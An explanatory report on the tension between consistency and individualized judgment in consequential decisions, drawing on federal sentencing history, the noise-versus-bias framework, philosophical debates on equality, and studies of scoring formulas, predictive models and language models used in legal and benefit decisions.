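# Consistency versus individualized judgment in AI systems making consequential decisions

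## What do consistency and individualized judgment mean?

People expect anyone who makes consequential decisions about others to be consistent and to exercise individualized judgment. Consistency means reaching the same decision in cases that are alike in relevant ways. Individualized judgment means weighing whatever is relevant in the particular case, including facts that no rule listed in advance. Courts, benefit offices, employers and hospitals want both, but often cannot fully have both. Many of them now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who is jailed, paid, hired or treated, and the makers of those systems often promise that like cases will be treated alike. American federal courts operated under a similar promise from 1987, when mandatory sentencing guidelines took effect, until the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker* in 2005.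 Researchers have closely studied sentencing under both the mandatory and the advisory guidelines, and their work provides evidence of the practical effects of mechanical consistency.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Gall v. United States* (2007) shows how two honest decision-makers can reach different decisions from the same file. In early 2000 Brian Gall, a second-year student at the University of Iowa, joined a group that sold ecstasy. He delivered pills for seven months, made more than $30,000, and then told the others he was leaving. He stopped using drugs, graduated and became a carpenter. Prosecutors indicted him three and a half years after he left the group, and he pleaded guilty. A probation officer calculated his guideline range, the span of months that the federal sentencing table gives for an offense level and a criminal history category, as 30 to 37 months in prison.

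The trial judge gave Gall 36 months of probation and no prison time, citing his withdrawal, his clean record since and his age at the time. The court of appeals reversed, reasoning that only extraordinary circumstances could justify a sentence so far below the range and that the judge had put too much weight on the withdrawal. The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge by seven votes to two, and nobody disputed the facts at any stage.

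The trial judge had and used discretion, which is the authority to choose among several permitted outcomes or standards. The hearing took place in May 2005, a few months after *Booker*. Half a year earlier, the judge would have had to stay inside the range unless the case fit one of a few narrow grounds for leaving it.

The prosecutor had pointed out that two of Gall's co-conspirators got 30 and 35 months. A disparity is unwarranted when no relevant difference between the cases justifies the difference in outcome. Unlike Gall, neither of the other two had withdrawn from the conspiracy. If withdrawal is relevant, the gap is warranted, and giving Gall 33 months would have treated unlike cases alike. Otherwise, the judge treated like cases differently. Comparing the sentences cannot settle this until someone decides which differences matter, and much of the argument over AI systems is about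 who should decide.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have older terms for the same problem, "rules" and "standards". A rule fixes in advance what follows from listed facts, while a standard names an aim and leaves the decider to apply it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the misdemeanor courts of Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, use one of each. Under the rule, anyone arrested for a misdemeanor outside a short list of more serious ones is promptly released on a standard bond, without an official weighing the case. For cases on the list, the courts use a standard. A magistrate who wants to demand money bail must find "clear and convincing evidence" that the person is a flight risk or a danger to the public. This specifies what the magistrate must look for and how sure to be, but not how to get from a given set of facts to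 an answer.

In the classic economic treatment, *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while whoever applies a standard gives it content afterwards. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to apply and make it harder for people to know in advance how the law will treat them. Rules are therefore most worthwhile where the same kind of case recurs often, because lawmakers bear the drafting cost only once. Harris County handles about 50,000 misdemeanor cases a year, a volume that makes rules, and software, attractive. The usual drawback of a rule is that it covers some cases outside its purpose and misses others within it.

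Kaplow also separates timing from complexity, so a rule can be long and intricate and a standard can be only three words long. This matters for AI because a formula with four hundred inputs is still a rule if people fixed its content before the case arrived.

On this view, a rule moves choice earlier but does not eliminate it. In this report, "upstream discretion" means the choices people make before a case is decided, when they write the rules, build the system or select the facts that enter it. "Designers" means everyone who determines how a decision system works, including the agency that buys it and the staff who configure it.

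Uniform treatment can also look consistent only because the listed facts omit a relevant difference between cases. Manchanda and colleagues found two Harris County cases that the court's data lists as the same offense, a Class A misdemeanor assault on a family member. In one, the defendant had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle. In the other, he had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child. The first defendant was released without having to pay and the second was not. The written reasons were based on how severe the violence was, which the data had no field for. A program working from the data alone would have had to treat the two men alike.

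### Three kinds of system

People say "algorithm" for at least three different things, and they stand in different relations to rules and standards.

A fixed scoring formula is a rule in the plainest sense. People choose the factors and the points, and anyone with the facts can redo the sum. The standard medical example is the Apgar score, for which staff rate a newborn from 0 to 2 on each of five signs and add up the ratings. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in Nesterak's interview *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, credited the score with removing almost all disagreement among physicians about whether an infant is healthy. The federal sentencing table is another example, although judges and probation officers have to settle many contested facts before they can use it.

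To train a predictive model, developers collect past cases, pick an outcome to predict, such as a missed court date, and run a program that adjusts the model's weights until its predictions fit the record. The law review essay *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* emphasizes how this differs from ordinary programming, in which a programmer writes out the rules and can say roughly what the program will do. A developer who trains a model supplies examples and gets back rules that may be hard to state. Designers still make choices, but they do so by selecting the data and the outcome to predict. Sunstein (2022), who is on the whole hopeful about such tools, accepts in *Governing by Algorithm?* that they can perpetuate discrimination if their inputs or the outcome they predict already reflect it.

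The third kind of system is a language model that reads a whole file (reports, letters, notes) along with an instruction in ordinary words, which can itself be a standard. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models and 35 human experts fictional case descriptions of people with conditions such as autism. It asked whether each person needed constant or long-term care because of a substantially limited capacity for independent living, a question that Polish disability boards have to answer. The regulations explain that capacity as the ability to meet "basic life needs" unaided, but they do not say what those needs are. The models and the 18 physicians took the phrase to mean mainly survival and self-care, and they granted support less often than the 17 psychologists,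 who gave more weight to communication and social life.

The human sample was small and made up of volunteers, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. No designer had specified that social needs do not count. The standard left that question open, and the models interpreted it much as one profession does and another does not. An agency that used one of these models would have applied that interpretation to every applicant, possibly without noticing. Language models' decisions can also change with wording that has nothing to do with the merits of a case. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports tests in which informal or colloquial phrasing flipped about 2 percent of a GPT model's verdicts and about 12 percent of a Llama model's.

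Any of the three can serve as advice or as full automation. Under full automation, the output takes effect without a person deciding the case. When the output is advice, an official sees it before deciding, and a decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. Manchanda and colleagues argue that people have to keep the power to override in court, because records contain errors and some cases are unusual in ways that no data field captures.

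How much freedom advice leaves a decision-maker depends on how hard it is to depart from it. Since *Booker* the guideline range has been advisory; the U.S. Supreme Court called it "the starting point and the initial benchmark" and told judges not to presume that it was reasonable. The court of appeals in Gall's case had nonetheless required a justification proportional to the percentage by which a sentence departed from the range. The Supreme Court rejected that test, partly because it came too close to presuming any sentence outside the range unreasonable, and partly because percentages measure departures poorly, since probation is a 100 percent departure whether the range is one month or a hundred years. An agency that calls its software advisory can likewise get something close to automation by requiring burdensome paperwork from staff who disagree with it.

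### Bias and noise

The best-known modern case for consistency is *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They separate two kinds of error using the example of a shooting range. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* uses the same example to introduce the book. If a team's shots cluster tightly but to one side of the bull's-eye, the team is biased. If they scatter all over the target, it is noisy. Bias is the average error in one direction, and noise is unwanted scatter among judgments of the same case. Bias in this sense is statistical and need not involve prejudice.

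The two combine in a simple way:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right sentence in a case is 4 years, and three judges, deciding separately, give 2, 4 and 9 years. Their errors are −2, 0 and +5, so the mean squared error is 29/3, or 9.67. Of this, bias² is 1, because the mean sentence is 5 years, one year too high. The remaining 26/3, or 8.67, is noise², the average of the squared distances of the sentences from their own mean (3, 1 and 4 years).

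| Who decides | Sentences (years) | Bias² | Noise² | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges | 2, 4, 9 | 1 | 8.67 | 9.67 |
| Uniform rule of 5 years | 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform rule of 8 years | 8, 8, 8 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The 5-year rule only copies the judges' average, including its mistake, yet it removes nine tenths of the error. The 8-year rule is just as consistent but produces more error than the judges it replaced. Consistency helps only if the common level is close enough to the right one, and somebody has to choose that level.

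On this measure, any rule that sets a sentence between about 0.9 and 7.1 years beats these three judges. That wide margin is a real point in favor of rules, though it comes partly from squaring the errors, which makes the 9-year sentence count very heavily. If we use plain distance from the right answer instead, the judges miss by 2.33 years on average, and the rule has to land between about 1.7 and 6.3 years to beat them.

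The example also has only one case. If we add a second defendant who looks identical on the listed facts but who, like Gall, had quit long before the arrest, and whose right sentence is 1 year, the 5-year rule is off by one year in the first case and four in the second. Its average squared error is then 8.5, nearly as high as the judges' error in the first case, even though the rule still has no noise.

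*Noise* divides the scatter further. Level noise comes from some judges being harsher than others overall. Pattern noise comes from judges reacting differently to particular cases, as when one is hard on fraud and lenient on drugs and another is the reverse. It takes more than one case to tell them apart. If the same three judges give 1, 3 and 8 years in a second case, the differences between them are unchanged, and all of the noise is level noise. If they give 8, 3 and 1, the lenient judge has become the harsh one; noise² is still 8.67, but only 0.5 of it is level noise and the other 8.17 is pattern noise. Part of pattern noise is a lasting feature of the judge. The rest is occasion noise, the effect of mood, fatigue or the weather, which could lead the same judge to decide the same file differently next week. Real courts show more than one kind of scatter. In Harris County, Manchanda and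 colleagues found that two similar cases ended the same way 76 percent of the time when one magistrate heard both, and only about 55 percent of the time when different magistrates heard them.

*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) instead classes level noise and stable pattern noise as each judge's own lasting bias and uses the word "noise" only for occasion noise. The distinction matters because averaging several opinions reduces independent errors but not shared ones. By Arbuzov's formula, twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones would. A single model that decides every case is the extreme example, since its biases can affect every decision and there is no second opinion to dilute them.

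A more basic difficulty is that the example stipulated a right answer. A forecast can eventually be checked against what happened, but nothing supplies the right answer for a judge's sentence, as the book concedes. In a passage quoted by Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, the book states that the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", because error presupposes a true value. An organization can still measure noise by giving the same file to several of its people and looking at the spread of their judgments. At an insurance company described in the book, executives had expected underwriters' judgments to vary by about 10 percent, but the figure was closer to 55 percent, as Nesterak recounts. But an audit of that kind can show only that people disagree, not which of them is right, so it gives no guidance on where to set a uniform rule. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial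 Intelligence* makes a related objection to the word "unwanted" in the definition of noise, questioning why, when some judges are lenient and others average, the lenient ones count as noisy. Calling them noisy presupposes that somebody has already decided how severe sentences should be.

### Two hypotheses

This leaves two hypotheses about what happens when an institution hands decisions to a mechanical system. The first is that consistency removes unfairness, because people's outcomes no longer depend on which official decides their case or what kind of day that official is having. Kahneman told Contagious that rules and algorithms are "noise free", so the same problem presented twice gets the same answer. Sunstein adds that a properly constructed algorithm can also reduce discrimination. The second hypothesis is that consistency moves the choice to designers. On this view, designers take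 over the discretion that a judge or caseworker used to exercise openly, one case at a time. They exercise it by choosing factors, data, targets and thresholds, and these choices affect everyone at once and are visible to fewer people.

Both hypotheses can be partly true. The 5-year rule in the example removes the scatter, and it also gives whoever picked five instead of eight a power that three judges used to share. How much of each happens in practice is an empirical question. If the first hypothesis is mostly right, differences in how similar people are treated should shrink under a mechanical system and not reappear at another stage of the process. If the second is mostly right, those differences should reappear, or outcomes should depend on design choices that could reasonably have been different.

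## Is treating like cases alike valuable in itself?

In the shooting-range example, inconsistency is bad because it makes decisions less accurate. But many people think something has gone wrong when two equally guilty people get different sentences, even if neither sentence is far from the right one. *Foolish Consistency* (Peters 1996), a law review article about why courts follow precedent, separates these two views. Some people value consistency only as a means to just decisions, while others value it as an end in itself, which a court may have to weigh against justice in the case at hand.

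Whether consistency is a means or an end matters when a rule or an earlier decision was wrong. If it is a means, a judge may still have practical reasons to follow a bad precedent, such as the plans people have based on it, but the fact that someone else got a bad result is not in itself a reason to repeat it. If consistency is an end, that fact is a reason. Peters rejects this conclusion and opens with Thomas Hobbes's remark that "No mans error becomes his own Law".

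### Equality and equity in Aristotle

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle discusses both equal shares and the need for exceptions. In a passage that Peters quotes, Aristotle says inequality exists when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. On this view, equality means shares in proportion to merit, so applying it requires first deciding what counts as merit.

Aristotle argues that a law has to speak universally, but that on some subjects no universal statement is correct. The lawgiver therefore goes by what holds for the most part, knowing that this will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle doesn't blame the lawgiver for these errors, because they result from the variety of human affairs. When the general wording mishandles a case, he thinks the case should be decided as the lawgiver would have decided it if present. He calls this equity, "a correction of law where it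 is defective owing to its universality", and compares it to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of a stone.

A judge applying equity in this sense asks what the lawgiver would have written after learning of the case, rather than following personal sympathies. The answer ought to cover the next case of the same kind, so an equitable exception can be as consistent as the rule it corrects. But equity requires someone with the authority to make the correction when the case arises, and full automation removes that authority.

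### Is the principle empty?

Westen (1982), in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, argued that "treat like cases alike" has no content of its own. Peters illustrates the argument with a statute under which people may practice law if, and only if, they pass the bar exam. Two applicants may be the same height or have the same taste in clothes, but neither similarity matters, and we know this only because the statute makes the exam the test. "Alike" then means that both are entitled to practice or that neither is. The principle reduces to "people with the same entitlement have the same entitlement," which is true but useless. Westen concluded that lawyers should drop the language of equality and argue directly about who is entitled to what.

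The dispute over Gall's sentence was also about which facts count. A company's promise that its software treats like cases alike means very little until the company specifies which facts the software compares.

The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt answered this question with an example, which Hellman retells in *Equality Under the Law* (2014), a workshop draft. Identical twins with identical backgrounds commit a burglary and are equally to blame. It is unclear whether probation or prison is the right sentence. One judge gives the first twin probation. A second judge, who thinks both twins belong in prison, must sentence the other. Greenawalt argues that this judge still has a reason to choose probation. That reason comes from the first twin's sentence, not from the standard for punishing burglars, which the second judge thinks calls for prison.

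If that is right, the principle isn't empty, and consistency has some value in itself. But the example favors this conclusion because the right sentence is uncertain and the possible mistake is a lenient one. Suppose instead that the first twin went to prison and the second judge is sure that probation was right. Few people would imprison the second twin to match the first. A defender of consistency could say that it still has weight here but is outweighed by the wrong of undeserved prison, though it is then hard to tell whether it has any weight at all. Peters argues that ordinary justice explains any appeal consistency has in these cases, and warns that errors accumulate when courts follow a wrong decision in later cases.

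Waldron (1991), in *The Substance of Equality*, accepts much of Westen's analysis but defends equality as a basis for choosing the principle that settles who gets what. His example is Israel during the Iraqi missile attacks of 1991, when, as he describes it, the government gave gas masks to citizens but not to people in the occupied territories, saying that there were too few to go around. Officials could apply "citizens first" with perfect consistency, but Waldron objects that nobody who gave everyone's interests equal concern would choose it, because it does nothing for noncitizens, who face the same missiles. Equal concern could justify giving masks first to rescue workers, because everyone has an interest in being rescued. It could also justify giving them first to the most vulnerable. For example, if people without a sealed room run a 50 percent risk of harm and everyone else runs 10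 percent, giving masks to the first group brings the two risks close together.

Equal concern doesn't settle whether rescuers or the vulnerable should come first, but it has some content because it rules out some options. It also differs from consistency, because it applies mainly to the people who write a rule, and officials who apply a bad rule uniformly can violate equal concern every time.

### Comparative and noncomparative justice

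Whether Greenawalt's second twin has a claim to probation depends on whether justice in punishment involves comparing people. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose distinction Waldron explains, called a standard noncomparative if what a person is due under it depends only on facts about that person. The right to demonstrate peacefully is an example, since each citizen has it whatever happens to other citizens. Under a comparative standard, what a person is due depends on how their share compares with other people's. Voting is an example, since the value of a vote lies in its weight relative to other votes. Some injustices involve no inequality, as in the philosopher William Frankena's example of a ruler who boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself.

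Philosophers disagree about whether the justice of a punishment depends partly on how others are punished. Avraham and Statman (2013), in *More on the Comparative Nature of Desert*, imagine that Adam and Eve have the same record and deserve the same punishment, but Adam gets it and Eve gets a lighter one. The question is whether Adam's punishment can be unjust even though he deserves it. Alexander (2018), in *Retributive Justice*, holds that retributive justice should be noncomparative. On that view, Adam has no complaint, and the only mistake is that Eve's punishment was too light.

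Yost (2015) objects that, on the noncomparative view, the inequality is not unjust if courts punish poor people and people of color as they deserve but are lenient with everyone else. Yost thinks this view has significantly influenced how American courts read the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws, and argues for a conception of desert that makes comparison essential.

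Something does seem wrong with such a system, but the wrong may lie more in the reason for the gap between the sentences than in the gap itself. If Eve happened to draw a lenient judge, Adam was unlucky. If the judge was lenient with Eve because of her race, the judge showed less concern for Adam, which violates Waldron's requirement of equal concern. Disparity between judges is mostly a matter of luck. On a noncomparative view, it is evidence that some judges are getting sentences wrong, but it is not a further injustice.

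### Rules that knowingly get cases wrong

Rules also treat *unlike* cases alike, and the legal scholar Frederick Schauer has defended them for doing so. Hellman gives the example of a minimum age for a driver's license. If the age is sixteen, the rule bars some safe fifteen-year-olds from driving and allows some reckless seventeen-year-olds to drive. In a passage Hellman quotes from *Profiles, Probabilities and Stereotypes* (2003), Schauer writes that treating unlike cases alike "is what lies at the heart of the idea of equality".

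Voting makes it plausible that overlooking a real difference between people can be a way of respecting them. Adults differ enormously in what they know about public affairs, but democracies give each of them one vote. Waldron observes that defenders of equal votes deliberately use a crude measure, asking whether someone can reason and ignoring how well.

Hellman accepts part of this and objects to the rest. A mature fifteen-year-old and a mature seventeen-year-old are alike for the purpose of the age limit, but the law treats the younger one worse. In that case the younger one only has to wait a short time, but other rules can do much more harm. Federal law forbids "material support" for terrorist organizations in order to reduce terrorism, yet the ban also covers people who wanted to reduce it by teaching members of the Kurdistan Workers Party how to use international law to settle disputes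 peacefully. The Supreme Court upheld the ban.

The usual reason for keeping such a rule is that officials with the power to make exceptions will make bad ones as well as good ones. An examiner who judged maturity by interview might turn away teenagers the age limit would have admitted. This argument treats consistency as a means to fewer mistakes, and its strength depends on how often the rule goes wrong compared with the examiner. Schauer's remark about equality goes further, since it gives officials a reason to apply the rule even in a case they know it gets wrong. Aristotle also accepted imperfect general laws, but he wanted someone to correct them in the cases they got wrong.

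### Consistency and the death penalty

American constitutional law requires death sentences to be both consistent and individualized. Hellman recounts that evidence of racial disparities led the Supreme Court to require judges and juries to follow meaningful criteria that limit their discretion. In the 1970s, many states adopted mandatory death sentences, which would seem to maximize consistency. The Court rejected them in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), requiring "consideration of the character and record of the individual offender". Two years later, in *Lockett v. Ohio*, it held that defendants in capital cases are entitled to individualized sentencing because death is so serious and irrevocable.

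Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, review these cases and add that mandatory sentences had not worked as intended, because many juries refused to convict murderers when conviction meant automatic death. In 2012 the Court extended the requirement to juvenile sentences of life without parole. The legal scholar William Berry has argued for extending it to every felony, because a conviction can deprive people of their vote, housing and work long after release.

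Consistency and individualized judgment conflict. Criteria that limit discretion exclude facts, and any excluded fact might make a particular defendant less blameworthy. Justice Antonin Scalia mocked the idea that this was a mere tension, comparing it to the one "between the Allies and the Axis Powers in World War II". Justice Harry Blackmun wrote more generally in *Callins v. Collins* (1994), "A step toward consistency is a step away from fairness."

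### Testing Blackmun's claim

Critics of sentencing guidelines have made the same claim about prison terms, where it is possible to work out when it would be true. Grunwald (2015), in *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis*, assumes that every case has an ideal sentence, whatever the correct theory of punishment, and measures unfairness as the distance between that sentence and the actual one. Guidelines can affect fairness in two ways. They may shift the average sentence away from the ideal by stopping judges from considering a relevant fact. For example, if judges usually took two years off a robbery sentence when the gun was unloaded, guidelines that do not distinguish loaded guns from unloaded ones would raise the average sentence for unloaded-gun robberies by two years. But guidelines also have an effect that Blackmun's claim leaves out, which is to narrow the spread of sentences among people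 who deserve the same one, bringing many sentences closer to the ideal.

To compare the two effects, Grunwald generated 10,000 sentences from a bell curve with an average of eight years and assumed that eight years was exactly right, which is generous to Blackmun. Grunwald then raised the average by up to 50 percent and reduced the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, by up to 35 percent, in steps of one percent. For each combination, Grunwald checked whether sentences were, on average, closer to eight years than before. The table shows the largest increase in the average that each reduction in spread could offset.

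| Standard deviation before guidelines | Shift offset by a 10% reduction in spread | Shift offset by a 20% reduction in spread |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 28% (2.2 years) | 40% (3.2 years) |
| 4 years | 20% (1.6 years) | 28% (2.2 years) |
| 2 years | 10% (0.8 years) | 15% (1.2 years) |

Grunwald reviews studies in which several judges considered the same file. The standard deviation of their sentences was 30 to 60 percent of the average. For an eight-year average, that is 2.4 to 4.8 years, so the middle row is probably the most realistic.

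The equation from the shooting-range example shows why a modest gain in uniformity offsets so much bias. With a standard deviation of two years, noise² is 4. Reducing the spread by a tenth, to 1.8 years, lowers noise² to 3.24. A bias² of 0.76 would bring the total back to 4, and that is a bias of 0.87 years, or 11 percent of eight years. Grunwald's simulation also gave 11 percent when he used squared distances. Small biases shrink when we square them, so they add little to the total.

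Blackmun's claim can therefore be true of particular groups, but it is not true in general. If the average sentence for unloaded-gun robberies was eight years, the two-year increase is a bias of 25 percent. Reducing the standard deviation by 10 percent would more than offset that bias if the standard deviation had been six years, but not if it had been four or two. Grunwald suggests that commissions should write guidelines for the offenses on which judges disagree most, and questions the practice of covering every offense.

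The case for guidelines should also seem weaker to someone who thinks it much worse to punish too much than too little. When Grunwald squared the distance for sentences that were too long but not for those that were too short, a 10 percent reduction in the widest spread offset a bias of only 11 percent instead of 28. There were no estimates of how much bias guidelines introduce, so Grunwald tried a wide range of values. The simulation therefore shows how much bias a gain in uniformity can offset, but not whether any real guidelines stayed within that limit. It also suits prison terms better than the death sentences Blackmun was writing about, where a sentence cannot be nearly right.

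Grunwald measures fairness by how close each sentence comes to what the defendant deserves, without comparing defendants. Uniformity helps only by bringing sentences closer to that standard, so even someone who sees no injustice in Adam's punishment can still accept the argument. The argument supports keeping an imperfect rule as long as the rule does less harm than the disagreement it replaced, but it gives no reason to keep the rule's mistakes once someone knows how to fix them.

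### The right to be an exception

Someone whom a rule fits badly may still object to it, even if it gives better results on average. Philosophers discuss this complaint in terms of a right to be treated as an individual. According to Cen and Raghavan, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen considered such a right as an answer to statistical discrimination, the practice of treating people as though they were the average of others like them.

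A right that prohibited generalizing would prohibit nearly all judgment, human or mechanical, because human judges generalize too. Even the facts in Gall's favor matter partly because of what we know about other people. And not every generalization is objectionable. To use one of Cen and Raghavan's examples, a landlord may ban pets without assessing each animal.

Cen and Raghavan nonetheless think that rules derived from data need special care. If popular hiring software underrates someone, that person may lose one job after another, whereas human employers tend to make different mistakes. Such rules can also change unpredictably when developers add a single data point, which makes it hard to predict who the exceptions will be. They propose a "right to be an exception". Under this right, a decision-maker may not presume that a rule fits the person at hand, however accurate it is overall,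 and must take more care to check that it fits when the decision could do more harm. They assess that care by individualization, uncertainty and harm.

A decision is more individualized when it uses more relevant information about the person. More information is usually better, but it can reduce the evidence behind a prediction. Suppose a program makes predictions about a patient from the most similar past patients. If its developers add the patient's height and weight for every year of life, the comparison becomes more personal, but fewer past patients will be similar. Cen and Raghavan also say that most data-driven rules cannot take a new kind of fact into account, whereas a judge can do so on learning that a defendant has dependents. That limit applies to scoring formulas and most predictive models, but much less to language models that read a whole file.

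More information can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, but it cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from events that are still undetermined. How well a student does in college, for example, depends on future friends, tutoring and part-time work, and on the student's own choices. Cen and Raghavan argue that anyone who treats a forecast as certain holds the student responsible for how earlier students performed.

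The more harm a decision could do, the less uncertainty is acceptable. In one extreme example, someone must decide whether to confine a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will one day commit murder. Even a rule that used every fact available at birth would leave far too much unknown to justify confinement.

Violating the right is different from making a mistake. A judge who sentenced by flipping a coin would sometimes reach the correct result but would violate the right every time, while a decision-maker who took proper care could be wrong without violating it. The distinction is useful where nobody can ever identify the mistakes. A defendant kept in jail before trial cannot prove that he would have come to court, but he can ask what justified the decision. Cen and Raghavan criticize *State v. Loomis* (2016) on these grounds. In that case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court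 upheld the use of a risk score in sentencing and accepted the tool's use of gender because it improved accuracy. They reply that accuracy is an average and cannot establish that the score was suitable for Eric Loomis.

The proposal has weak points. A decision-maker has to be "sufficiently confident" that the person is not an exception, but Cen and Raghavan set no threshold, so whoever sets one has a good deal of discretion before any individual case is decided. Their framework also starts with harm to the person the decision is about. Releasing a defendant may endanger others, but harm to them counts only as a defense that the decision-maker can raise after a challenge.

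### Can an algorithm do without general principles?

Moral particularists raise a more radical objection to mechanical consistency. They hold that whether a fact counts for or against someone depends on the other facts, so no list of principles can fix its weight in advance. A close relationship with the victim might make a theft worse, because it betrays trust, but make an assault easier to understand if the victim had abused the offender for years. A formula that gives each factor a fixed number of points cannot account for this difference.

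*Predicting Proportionality* argues that a different kind of algorithm can. Its designers would train it to predict what sentence a judge in the same jurisdiction would regard as proportionate to the crime, rather than write sentencing principles into it. This requires no agreement on the purposes of punishment, only some correlation between the facts of cases and the sentences judges impose. The paper remarks that it would be surprising and rather disturbing if there were none. Particularists can accept this much, since they too can agree that two cases cannot differ morally unless they differ in some fact. A judge who sentences two people differently should therefore be able to point to a difference between them.

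The argument refutes the claim that particularism rules out algorithms altogether. A program can predict the right sentence without any principle that explains why it is right. But it predicts judges' opinions, including any prejudice they share. Past sentences are also a poor guide in the cases that most worry particularists, where one unusual fact changes the significance of all the others. *Predicting Proportionality* acknowledges these as "broken leg" cases, in which an improbable event undermines an otherwise reliable prediction. Someone would have to watch for them and override the prediction.

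## How did federal sentencing move from discretion to mandatory rules and back?

Before 1987, federal judges had no general sentencing rule to follow. Congress set a maximum sentence for each crime, and judges could choose anything up to it. For armed bank robbery, that meant anything from probation to 25 years. Judges did not have to explain their choice, and courts of appeals almost never reviewed it. A parole commission then decided when to release each prisoner. The theory was that nobody could predict at sentencing how long a person would take to reform, so officials should decide later, after watching the prisoner's progress. Defendants often served only about a third of their sentences, according to the original introduction to the guidelines, reprinted in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 836*.

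Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, attacked this system in *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1973). He objected mainly to the lack of agreed purposes or criteria for judges to apply, rather than to the length of sentences. A defendant's sentence therefore depended on which judge he got, and Frankel called judges' power "terrifying and intolerable" in a society that believed in the rule of law. He wanted a permanent commission to write sentencing rules, and a checklist that would grade the relevant factors numerically where possible. He also suggested computers as an aid to orderly thought about sentences.

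### The 1984 Act and the Commission

Congress adopted much of this plan in the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. The act abolished parole, so prisoners would serve the sentence the judge announced, less about 15 percent for good behavior. It also created the U.S. Sentencing Commission, a judicial-branch agency with seven voting members, to write the guidelines.

Congress told the Commission to write guidelines that avoided unwarranted disparities among defendants with similar records who had committed similar crimes, but that left enough flexibility for individualized sentences when a case had features the guidelines did not cover. In its 1987 introduction, the Commission admitted that it had found "no completely satisfying solution". Giving every offender five years would be uniform but unjust, because it would ignore differences such as whether a bank robber hid the gun or brandished it, and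 whether he tied up the guard or only pushed him. But each distinction the Commission added would give courts another fact to decide, and different courts would decide it differently, bringing back the disparity that the guidelines were supposed to reduce.

In 1986 the Commission tried to design a system that would count all the harm a defendant had actually done, whatever the charge. One proposal for adding up the harms used quadratic roots, and the Commission gave up on the approach as unworkable. It settled on a shorter list of distinctions, taken largely from a study of 10,000 past cases, though it also made policy choices of its own.

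Defendants soon argued that Congress had no power to hand this job to a commission. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989). The majority wrote, as quoted in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Booker Report 2012* (2012), that the guidelines "do no more than fetter the discretion of sentencing judges". Justice Scalia, the only dissenter, called the Commission "a sort of junior-varsity Congress". Both descriptions seem right, since the guidelines took discretion from judges and the Commission gained power.

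### How the table works

The sentencing table has 43 rows, one for each offense level, and six columns, one for each criminal history category. A probation officer starts with the base level for the crime, adds or subtracts levels for particular facts, and then scores the defendant's earlier sentences to find the column. The sentencing range is in the cell where the row and column meet. By statute, the top of a range may exceed the bottom by no more than 25 percent or six months, whichever is greater.

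Suppose a man with no record robs a shop, shows the clerk a gun, takes $5,000 and pleads guilty early. Robbery has a base level of 20. Brandishing a gun adds 5 levels, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2025). Accepting responsibility subtracts 3 levels. The judge grants two of these, and the third requires a motion from the prosecutor. The total is 22, for which the first column of the current table gives a range of 41 to 51 months, as reproduced in the Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026). The statute lets this range span at most a quarter of its minimum, or 10.25 months, so in whole months it is as wide as permitted.

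Small changes in the facts move the range as follows.

| Shop robbery, except as noted | Level | No record (category I) | Some record (category III) | Longest record (category VI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a gun, pleads guilty | 20 + 5 − 3 = 22 | 41–51 months | 51–63 months | 84–105 months |
| Points the gun at the clerk, pleads guilty | 20 + 6 − 3 = 23 | 46–57 months | 57–71 months | 92–115 months |
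| Shows a gun in a bank, pleads guilty | 20 + 2 + 5 − 3 = 24 | 51–63 months | 63–78 months | 100–125 months |
| Shows a gun, loses at trial | 20 + 5 = 25 | 57–71 months | 70–87 months | 110–137 months |

The Commission made neighboring ranges overlap so that lawyers would have less reason to fight over a single level. A sentence of 48 months, for example, fits both level 22 and level 23. An increase of six levels roughly doubles the sentence anywhere in the table.

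The example leaves out two complications. Since 2023, some defendants with no criminal history points have had their offense level reduced by two, but those who used violence or a gun don't qualify. If the prosecutor files a separate charge for brandishing the gun, the man faces a mandatory minimum sentence set by statute, on top of his sentence for the robbery.

The arithmetic is mechanical, but judges still have to decide what counts as brandishing. Until November 2025, when a robber pointed a gun at someone, some courts added 5 levels for brandishing it and others added 6 for "otherwise" using it. Ten courts of appeals had also split evenly over whether holding people at gunpoint "physically restrained" them, which added 2 more. The total increase for the same act therefore ranged from 5 to 8 levels. For the man in the example, the sentencing range could be 41 to 51 months or 57 to 71.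 The Commission had warned about this kind of disparity in 1987 but did not fix it until 2025, when it set the increase at 6 levels and limited the restraint increase to physical contact or confinement.

### Departures and the tightening of 2003

Under the mandatory guidelines, judges could depart from the sentencing range if they found a circumstance that the Commission had not adequately considered. The Commission described each guideline as covering a "heartland" of typical cases and left departures for atypical ones. It expected few departures and ruled out some grounds for them entirely, including a defendant's lack of guidance as a youth.

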